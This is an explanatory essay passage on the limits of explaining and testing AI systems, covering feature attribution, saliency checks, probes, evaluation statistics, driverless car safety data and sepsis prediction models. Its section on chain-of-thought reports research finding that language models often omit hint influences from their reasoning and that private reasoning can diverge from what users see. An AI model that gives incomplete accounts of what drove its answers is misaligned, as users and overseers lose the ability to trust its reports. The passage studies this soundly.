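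The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is about what "important" should mean. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) explicitly states the critics' premise that a feature absent from every sufficient reason should get no importance. Someone who follows the interpretation used in *shapr*, where a Shapley value is roughly the change in the prediction that comes from knowing a fact, need not accept that premise. Learning of A's default does lower the expected output until the savings are known. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) make a more general point that supports this defence in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They regard explanations as statistics about a function, like an average or a correlation, and want researchers to say which human question each statistic answers.

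The defence works, but it greatly limits what the numbers can explain. A customer who sees "guarantor −0.5, savings 0" will take it as the reason for the rate, and few lenders would add that it is an average over the different orders in which the facts could be learned. The numbers might still be useful to a loan officer who wants to know how each fact usually moves an estimate.

The critics have since narrowed their complaint. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the choice of $v$ rather than Shapley's formula, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) builds corrected scores from the logic of sufficient reasons. In the simplest version, $v(S)$ is 1 if the facts in $S$ fix the decision and 0 otherwise. A's savings then score 1. B's default and low savings score 1/2 each, and C's savings score 2/3, with 1/6 each for the income and the clean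 record. These scores are a much better match for what the rule does. But they are at least as hard to compute as the old ones, which for a large network brings back the problem SHAP was supposed to avoid.

The SHAP tool's scores can also differ from the exact Shapley values they are meant to approximate. Huang and Marques-Silva compared them on models small enough for exact values to be computed, and the two sets of scores almost never ranked the features in the same order.

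### Would a higher income have helped?

B's Shapley values are −5/12 for savings, −7/24 for the default and +1/12 for income. The lender ignores the income of anyone with a past default, so earning more wouldn't improve B's chances of a loan, though B might conclude from the positive value for income that it would.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the features' shares add up to the model's output minus its average output. Second, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a blank input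 to the real one.

A score that depends only on income shows why. An applicant who earns 45,000 has a score of 0.6, and the average score is 0.5, so income gets a share of 0.1. In one model, the score rises with income around 45,000. In another it falls, but the scores of people with much higher or lower incomes keep the average at 0.5. Both models give income a share of 0.1, so the applicant can't tell from this number whether a raise would help.

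Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical test in which a user sees the attribution and must decide whether the model's output rises or falls near the case being explained. Guessing by coin toss is right half the time for rising models and half the time for falling ones, so the two success rates add up to 100%. If the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no way of reading the attribution makes the two worst-case success rates add up to more than that.

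This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent failures in the average case, both in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets. They mention a study of which entry criteria clinical trials could drop. Its researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patient survival, which doesn't necessarily follow.

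Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. For B, this means entering savings of 6,000, then 7,000, and so on. After fifteen runs, B knows that 20,000 is enough. B couldn't have learned that from the SHAP numbers, however carefully they were computed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when some features carry nearly the same information, such as income and rent. Two networks may be equally accurate although one relies more on income and the other more on rent. A faithful ranking must then order the two features differently for each network, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, so it can't be both faithful and stable. The argument takes four lines, and the paper includes a version checked in Lean.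 The result matters most to a lender that retrains its model every month, because customers may get a different "main reason" each time although the decisions hardly change. It matters less to someone explaining one fixed network, who can do without stability.

### Pictures that ignore the model

For image classifiers, an attribution is usually a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels are supposed to have mattered most. A map that outlines a bird looks convincing when the network labels the image "bird". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests of whether such maps depend on the network at all.

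The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change too. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network can only guess on new images, and a map that explains how images relate to their labels should differ from the one for the network trained on the correct labels.

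The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. GradCAM, a coarser method based on the last layer of image filters, also passed. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values while working back through the network, failed because it produced nearly the same maps after every weight was randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps of GradCAM and Guided BackProp, also failed.

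Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised only the network's top layers, the positive and negative signs in the method's maps quickly lost any relation to the original ones. But the shape of the bird remained visible, because the method multiplies its values by the image itself, so somebody looking at the map could easily have believed that the network still worked. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using the network, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the maps.

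Guided BackProp did better in a later test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects and trained different networks to recognise one or the other. Guided BackProp highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The result of the randomisation test therefore depends on the images. When an image contains only one object, even a poor method will probably highlight it. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that a method works, because its maps can change whenever the weights change and still be wrong.

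### When explanations disagree

Different methods often explain the same decision differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the resulting explanations disagree.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four data sets. One held seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants, with the risk label that COMPAS had given them. The methods agreed fairly often about which five facts mattered most for a neural network's prediction, but some agreement was guaranteed because any two lists of five facts out of seven share at least three. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite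 orders for some defendants. The disagreement was worse for news articles, where every word is a feature. Among each method's top 11 words, most pairs had the same word in the same place less than 10% of the time.

On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the importance of patches similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were practically unrelated.

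The gradient and SHAP can disagree and both be correct, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an input, while SHAP compares the input with the average. But people use them as if they measured the same thing. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When they thought SHAP's explanation disagreed with another method's, they chose SHAP about two thirds of the time, though this doesn't show that SHAP was right.

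Even a faithful explanation may not help a person make a better decision. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists misunderstood interpretability tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. In another study, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, models meant to be readable sometimes made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes, which is a caution for Rudin's case for such models too. Explanations can also be made to mislead, so a plausible explanation from the party under scrutiny is weak evidence on its own.

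### Dead salmons

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, and that its findings should have to pass statistical tests. The paper discusses probes, small models that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict from one layer of a language model whether a film review is positive, researchers may conclude that the layer represents sentiment.

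The paper's test repeats the whole analysis on networks with the same design and random weights. Let $T$ be the probe's accuracy on the trained network, and let $k$ be the number of random networks, out of $n$, on which a probe does at least as well. Then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

is the p-value, and a small one means that random weights rarely produce such a good result. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

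On BERT, an early language model, probes for sentiment clearly beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Random layers still pass on some information about the words in a review, and words like "awful" are enough for a decent guess. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment tested whether a small model called Pythia encodes the locations of places. By the final layers, probes on Pythia did significantly better than probes on its randomised versions.

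BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The experiment used only 1,000 sentences and averaged the activity over all the words in each, and the later layers showed an upward trend. But the result does show that doing better than chance is the wrong standard. The paper suggests several other comparisons, such as partly trained networks, and most take little computing power.

A harder problem remains when several explanations fit equally well. The paper's example is a tiny network in which two units, $p$ and $q$, both copy the input $x$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often look for the part that produces the output by switching other parts off. If they switch off $q$, the output is still right, so $p$ seems to explain it, but if they switch off $p$ instead, $q$ seems to explain it. More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. Forcing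 either unit to 1 when $x$ is 0 makes the output 1, which shows that an account of the network needs both.

C's approval has the same structure, with two grounds that are each enough, which is why the narrow version of LIME failed on it. Anyone can see which experiment to try in a small network, but nobody knows in advance which experiments would separate the overlapping mechanisms of a large one.

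### When a language model explains itself

A chatbot can give reasons for its answer. Many language models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. This text reads like an explanation, but the model learned to produce it in training, and the text may leave out what influenced the answer.

Researchers often test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with an added hint such as "I think the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that influence. If the answer switches on 60 questions and the reasoning mentions the hint on 24 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. This figure depends on what counts as a mention, and some answers would have switched by chance.

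Other tests change the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after most of its reasoning is removed, the answer probably did not depend on the missing text. If an inserted error such as $3 \times 4 = 13$ does not change the answer, the model was probably not using that step.

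The results vary a lot. *Lie to Me* reports that three models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged hints much more often than ordinary models did, but that study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The second figure may look worse than it is, because a model that would have solved the puzzle anyway has no influence to report. Still, the gap is so wide that one type of hint is not enough to judge a model's honesty about its reasons. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

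Some models keep their reasoning separate from the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases where the two diverge. If a model mentions a hint in its private reasoning but not in its answer, a developer who reads both can notice the hint's influence, while the user can't.

The paper also cites a 2025 post with the opposite view, "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'", by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. There is a good argument for this view. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but if a task needs more steps than the network can carry out at once, the model has to write out intermediate steps, so the important ones are more likely to appear in the text. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a bias that takes no working out. This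 is a problem for B, who needs evidence about bias. A lender's chatbot could show every step of an affordability calculation correctly and never mention that B's postcode had tipped the decision.

### AI systems that describe other models

Large networks have too many units for people to inspect one by one, so researchers have used language models to do it. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the units of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages in which a unit was highly active and wrote a short description, such as "mentions of money". It then predicted, from the description alone, how active the unit would be on each word of other passages. The better the predictions matched the unit's real activity, the higher the description scored.

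Scoring a description by how well it predicts a unit's activity partly answers the objection that if one AI explains another, someone has to check the explainer. A wrong description leads to bad predictions, however fluent it is. But the score only measures how well the description predicts when the unit is active. If the rest of the network doesn't use the unit's output, a description such as "mentions of money" can score well without explaining any of the model's answers.

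Results from random networks also cast doubt on descriptions of what a network's signals mean. Many researchers now describe the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many signals, only a few of which are active at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues in which these tools found seemingly meaningful signals in language models with random weights. A model that writes descriptions could presumably give those signals sensible names too, because words about money, for example, have something in common before the network has calculated anything.

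A good description therefore needs two further checks. Researchers can run the same procedure on a randomised network and count the equally good descriptions that arise by chance. They can also change the unit's activity and check whether the model's answers change as the description predicts. The second check can miss a unit that matters, because other parts of a network sometimes take over when one is switched off, as $q$ did for $p$.

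## How many tests does a claim about an AI system need?

A lender that can't prove anything about its neural network or trust an explanation of it can still count the network's mistakes. Suppose a loan officer checks 1,000 of the network's decisions, picked at random, and finds no errors. The network may still make mistakes, because a network that gets one decision in 10,000 wrong would pass this check about nine times out of ten.

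### What a test without errors supports

If the true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 decisions the bound is 0.299%, so the lender can claim an error rate below 0.3%. It would need about three million error-free decisions to claim an error rate below one in a million.

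This limit is a 95% confidence bound, which means the method behind it gives a correct limit in 95% of samples. If twenty lenders each had a network with an error rate of exactly 0.3%, about one would find no errors in 1,000 decisions and wrongly claim a lower rate. A single lender can make the same mistake by testing twenty versions of its network and reporting only the one that passed.

One error in the sample raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The lender would then need nearly 1,600 decisions to claim an error rate below 0.3%, so it would have an incentive to find a reason not to count the error.

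### How far does a driverless car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this formula to traffic deaths. In 2013 the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is below the national one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

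Measuring a death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. A count of $x$ rare events is uncertain by about $\pm 1.96\sqrt{x}$, so an estimate within 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they sell the cars. Injuries are more common, so they are easier to study. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for the 95% bound.

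In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with their conclusion but notes that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. A company that keeps updating its software may never collect 275 million miles on one version.

Driverless taxis have now covered almost that distance. On 24 September 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, published results for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June. These miles don't pass Kalra and Paddock's test because they included at least one death. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was killed when another car hit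 them. This death counts because the national rate includes deaths whoever is at fault. Even a single death raises the bound for 271 million miles to about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and Waymo would need about 435 million miles to get it below 1.09. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to report deaths separately.

For less extreme outcomes, the company compares its record with what human drivers would have done over the same distance. These counts follow from the differences and percentages it publishes.

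| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but it is so far below 58 that chance is not a plausible explanation. A count of three is compatible with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, so if 58 is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. The evidence from single cities can be much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

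The human figures are estimates too. Waymo starts from police reports for the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

A subtler problem is what to count. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi company's record resembles a single driver's, so the fair comparison is the number of *crashed vehicles* per mile. Waymo uses this number. In the US in 2022 there were 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, and anyone who compared a fleet with the lower number would make it look much more dangerous than it is. (For the same reason,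 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is a rather strict standard for a fleet.)

Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's own breakdown makes this hard to believe. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15, while front-to-rear crashes, where emergency braking should help most, fell by only 48%. Waymo also cites a study carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which injury claims were 90% lower than for recent car models and 92% lower than for all cars. The objection that the average includes drunk and tired drivers is fair, but nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive.

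IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also provides some independent evidence. The institute, which US car insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers. Human drivers often don't report minor bumps, while Waymo has to report any contact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that the researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a "reasonable person" would have called the police. They left out 78% of the incidents as too minor, so the result depends heavily on that judgment. The injury figures are probably more reliable. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own result. The study covered only 50 million miles, from 2021 to 2024, and in Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human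 drivers.

All this is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets of these cities. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities get hardly any snow. The comparison also pools every software version the company has used, so a fault in the latest one could go unnoticed for a while among millions of miles driven by earlier versions.

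### The error bar on a benchmark score

Tests of language models seldom end without an error, so evaluators usually report the share of correct answers on a benchmark. For a model that gets 400 of 500 questions right, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary between samples of questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. A rival system that scores 82% on another 500 questions may therefore be no better.

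*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar ones. The error bar describes the model's likely score on that population. If someone cares only about these 500 questions and the model always gives the same answers, the 80% score is exact and needs no error bar.

The US standards agency takes up this distinction in new guidance. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the score on the fixed questions benchmark accuracy and the expected score on the wider population generalized accuracy, as ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports. To estimate the second, they recommend models that separate the ability of an AI system from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

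$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty},$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, and that the difficulties of the questions follow a bell curve. According to NIST's summary, a trial with 22 language models on three benchmarks gave correct estimates with less uncertainty than simple averaging did. The evaluators also learned which questions were hard. The gain depends on the assumptions about ability and difficulty being roughly right, though, while an average needs fewer of them.

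The simple formula also requires questions to be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 500 questions concern 100 passages of text, with five questions about each. If the model gets all five right when it understands a passage and all five wrong when it doesn't, there are only 100 independent observations, and the error bar grows from 3.5 to 7.8 points. In practice the error bar is somewhere in between, and Miller gives a formula that adds the correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this formula gave a standard error three times as large as the simple one did. Translating the same questions into several languages has a similar effect.

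Comparisons between two models are more precise if both answer the same questions. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 77%. If they answered separate sets of 500 questions, the 3-point difference would have an error bar of about 5 points, so it could easily be chance. But if they answered the same 500, questions that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference. If the first model got 30 questions right that the second got wrong, and the second got 15 right that the first got wrong, the error bar falls to 2.6 points, and the 3-point lead is probably real.

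In one of Miller's examples, a benchmark of 969 independent questions is enough to detect a 3-point difference between models 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes that the evaluator can calculate each model's expected score on a question exactly. If each model instead gives one answer that varies from run to run, about four times as many questions are needed under the same formula. Evaluators can recover some of this precision by asking every question several times. With 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

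Many of the more interesting benchmarks are far smaller, because experts take a long time to write hard questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using the standard formula on small samples. They simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy, and with 100 questions the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets every question right. With 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval that contains only 100%.

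Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For a score of 20 out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%, close to the 86% from the bound for error-free tests. They accept that Miller's formulas work on benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks, so there is little reason to risk the standard formula on small ones. In their simulations of small benchmarks with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave reliable intervals.

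### Guarantees for single predictions

An error bar describes a model's average performance, but an applicant like B wants to know how much to trust one prediction. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

Suppose the lender's network estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender wants sets that are right 90% of the time.

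1. Take 99 past borrowers whose loans the network did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each borrower a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to what really happened. A high score means that the outcome surprised the network.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new applicant, list every outcome with a score of 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

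An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying gets the set "repay". One with a 60% chance gets "repay or default", which means the network's prediction is inconclusive, and the lender can pass the case to a loan officer.

The proof ranks the new applicant's score together with the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It falls within the threshold if it is among the lowest 90, which has probability 90/100. This holds however large or badly trained the network is. But a bad network will produce many sets that contain both outcomes, which are always correct but don't help predict which outcome will occur.

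The guarantee is an average over applicants. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, the sets could be right for 94% of employees and only 54% of the self-employed, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The lender can calibrate each group separately, but then it needs enough past cases in every group. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 cases, a lender could easily end up with a threshold that produces correct sets for only 87% of future applicants.

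The proof also requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. This is difficult in lending because the lender only knows whether people repaid if it gave them a loan, so refused applicants like B are missing from the calibration cases. The 90% guarantee therefore holds for people similar to past borrowers, and B may not be one of them.

Randomised smoothing gives a different guarantee, that small changes to an input won't change the answer. A verifier can prove this for some networks from their arithmetic, but smoothing only requires running the network, so it also works for very large ones. The method adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the original image changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies overlaps so much with the old one that a label with a large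 majority must remain the most common.

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues worked out exactly how far the image can move. If the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a noisy copy gets the leading label with probability at least $p > \tfrac12$, the label is safe within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the method uses a confidence bound. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the bound for error-free tests says that $p$ is at least 99.7%. With $\sigma = 0.25$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this gives $R = 0.69$. A hundred times as many copies would raise it only to 1.0.

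A radius of 0.69 limits the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. If every pixel in a 784-pixel digit changes by the same amount, each can change by only about 0.025. The guarantee covers the majority vote, but the original network may still change its answer. More noise allows a larger radius, but it also hides more of the image, so the vote is wrong more often. Each bound also has a small chance of being wrong, which researchers usually set at 0.1%.

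### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Most testers cannot collect three million clean cases, but a popular chatbot may receive that many requests in a day. Two papers propose ways to predict rare failures from far fewer tests. Both rely on the fact that a language model can answer the same request in different ways, so each request has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. A request with a one-in-a-million risk will look safe in an ordinary test, but a tester who can estimate that probability will know that some risk exists.

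Suppose that, of 1,000 test requests, 100 have a risk of at least one in a million, ten have a risk of at least one in 100,000, and one has a risk of one in 10,000. Each time the group becomes ten times smaller, the risk becomes ten times larger. If this pattern continues, the worst of a million requests will have a risk of about one in ten. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century, gives conditions under which the largest values in a sample follow a regular pattern like this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses it to estimate how risks grow as more people use a model.

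*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each request, and then calculates the chance that at least one of $n$ future requests has a risk above some threshold $\tau$:

$$1 - F(\tau)^n,$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests with a risk of $\tau$ or less. If one request in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance of meeting at least one among the next 10,000 is 63%. The formula is easy, but $F(\tau)$ is hard to know when no request in the sample has come near the threshold. The extrapolation has to supply it, and a small error in the slope of the pattern can change the forecast many times over. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests that future work test how well the curves fit and add uncertainty estimates, which would make the forecasts much easier to trust.

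Testers can also search directly for requests that make a model fail. The same paper warns that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in use and miss others because the testers looked in the wrong place. Searching is still the better way to test a model against attackers, because they also search for failures and don't send typical requests.

The forecasts assume that future requests will resemble past ones, and all but one of the other methods assume that future cases will resemble their test cases. The exception is the radius from randomised smoothing, which concerns a single image, although the share of future images that get a correct label and a useful radius also depends on the assumption. More tests can't replace this assumption. If all of the lender's 1,000 clean decisions concerned people with steady jobs, the bound of 0.3% applies only to them. Three million more such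 decisions would make the bound much tighter, but the lender would know no more about the self-employed.

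## Why do systems that passed their tests fail in use?

A hospital that buys a prediction model has much the same problem as the lender whose tests covered only people with steady jobs. The developer tested the model on some patients, and the hospital needs to know whether it works on others. The usual way to find out is external validation, which means testing a model on people, places or times other than those its developers used.

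### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also supplies a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it, although outsiders had done little to check it.

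In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

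The model raised an alert in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients it missed.

Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would cut false alarms but miss more patients, and it wouldn't change the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The system may not have caused that reduction, but deaths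 matter more than the AUC, and the Michigan study didn't measure them.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, attributes the gap to differing definitions rather than errors in Epic's calculations. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, which made the task harder and partly explains why the model did worse there.

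The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people.

A system can also do well in tests that count predictions made too late to be useful. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which a sepsis prediction model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before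 a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model apparently relied on tests and treatments that doctors order once they already suspect sepsis, so it was more accurate when doctors no longer needed its warning.

### Did the new version fix it?

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which used a different definition of sepsis and let hospitals tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version at three hospitals near Boston.

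| Version and setting | What was scored | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Epic's own figures | Whole stay | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | Whole stay | 0.63 |
| 1, four health systems | Whole stay | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2, the same four systems, tuned | Whole stay | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2, the same four systems, tuned | Each score, against the next 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 |
| 2, Boston, untuned | Whole stay | 0.86 |
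| 2, Boston, untuned | Each score, against the next 8 hours | 0.62 |

The second version is clearly better. It beat the first at all four systems, and its AUC fell only slightly when the researchers ignored everything after a doctor first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But both Boston figures describe the same model and the same patients. Tuttle and colleagues got the higher one by taking the highest score of each stay and, for patients with sepsis, looking only at the eight hours before onset. Ward staff can't do that because they don't yet know when onset will be. When each score was judged separately, as a nurse sees them, the model gave 24 false alerts for every true one instead of six.

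Both studies point to local revalidation as the remedy, meaning that each hospital tests the model on its own patients before relying on it. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. But a small hospital may have too few cases for a precise test. If it has seen 50 patients with sepsis and the model caught 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 46% to 74%.

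Local tests also get harder to interpret once the alerts are live. Researchers usually identify sepsis partly by whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, and the patient then counts as a case the model predicted. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but they say this problem has no standard solution. A hospital can avoid the problem by first running the model silently, as the Boston hospitals did. The four health systems couldn't run both versions silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care.

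### Answers that leak into the data

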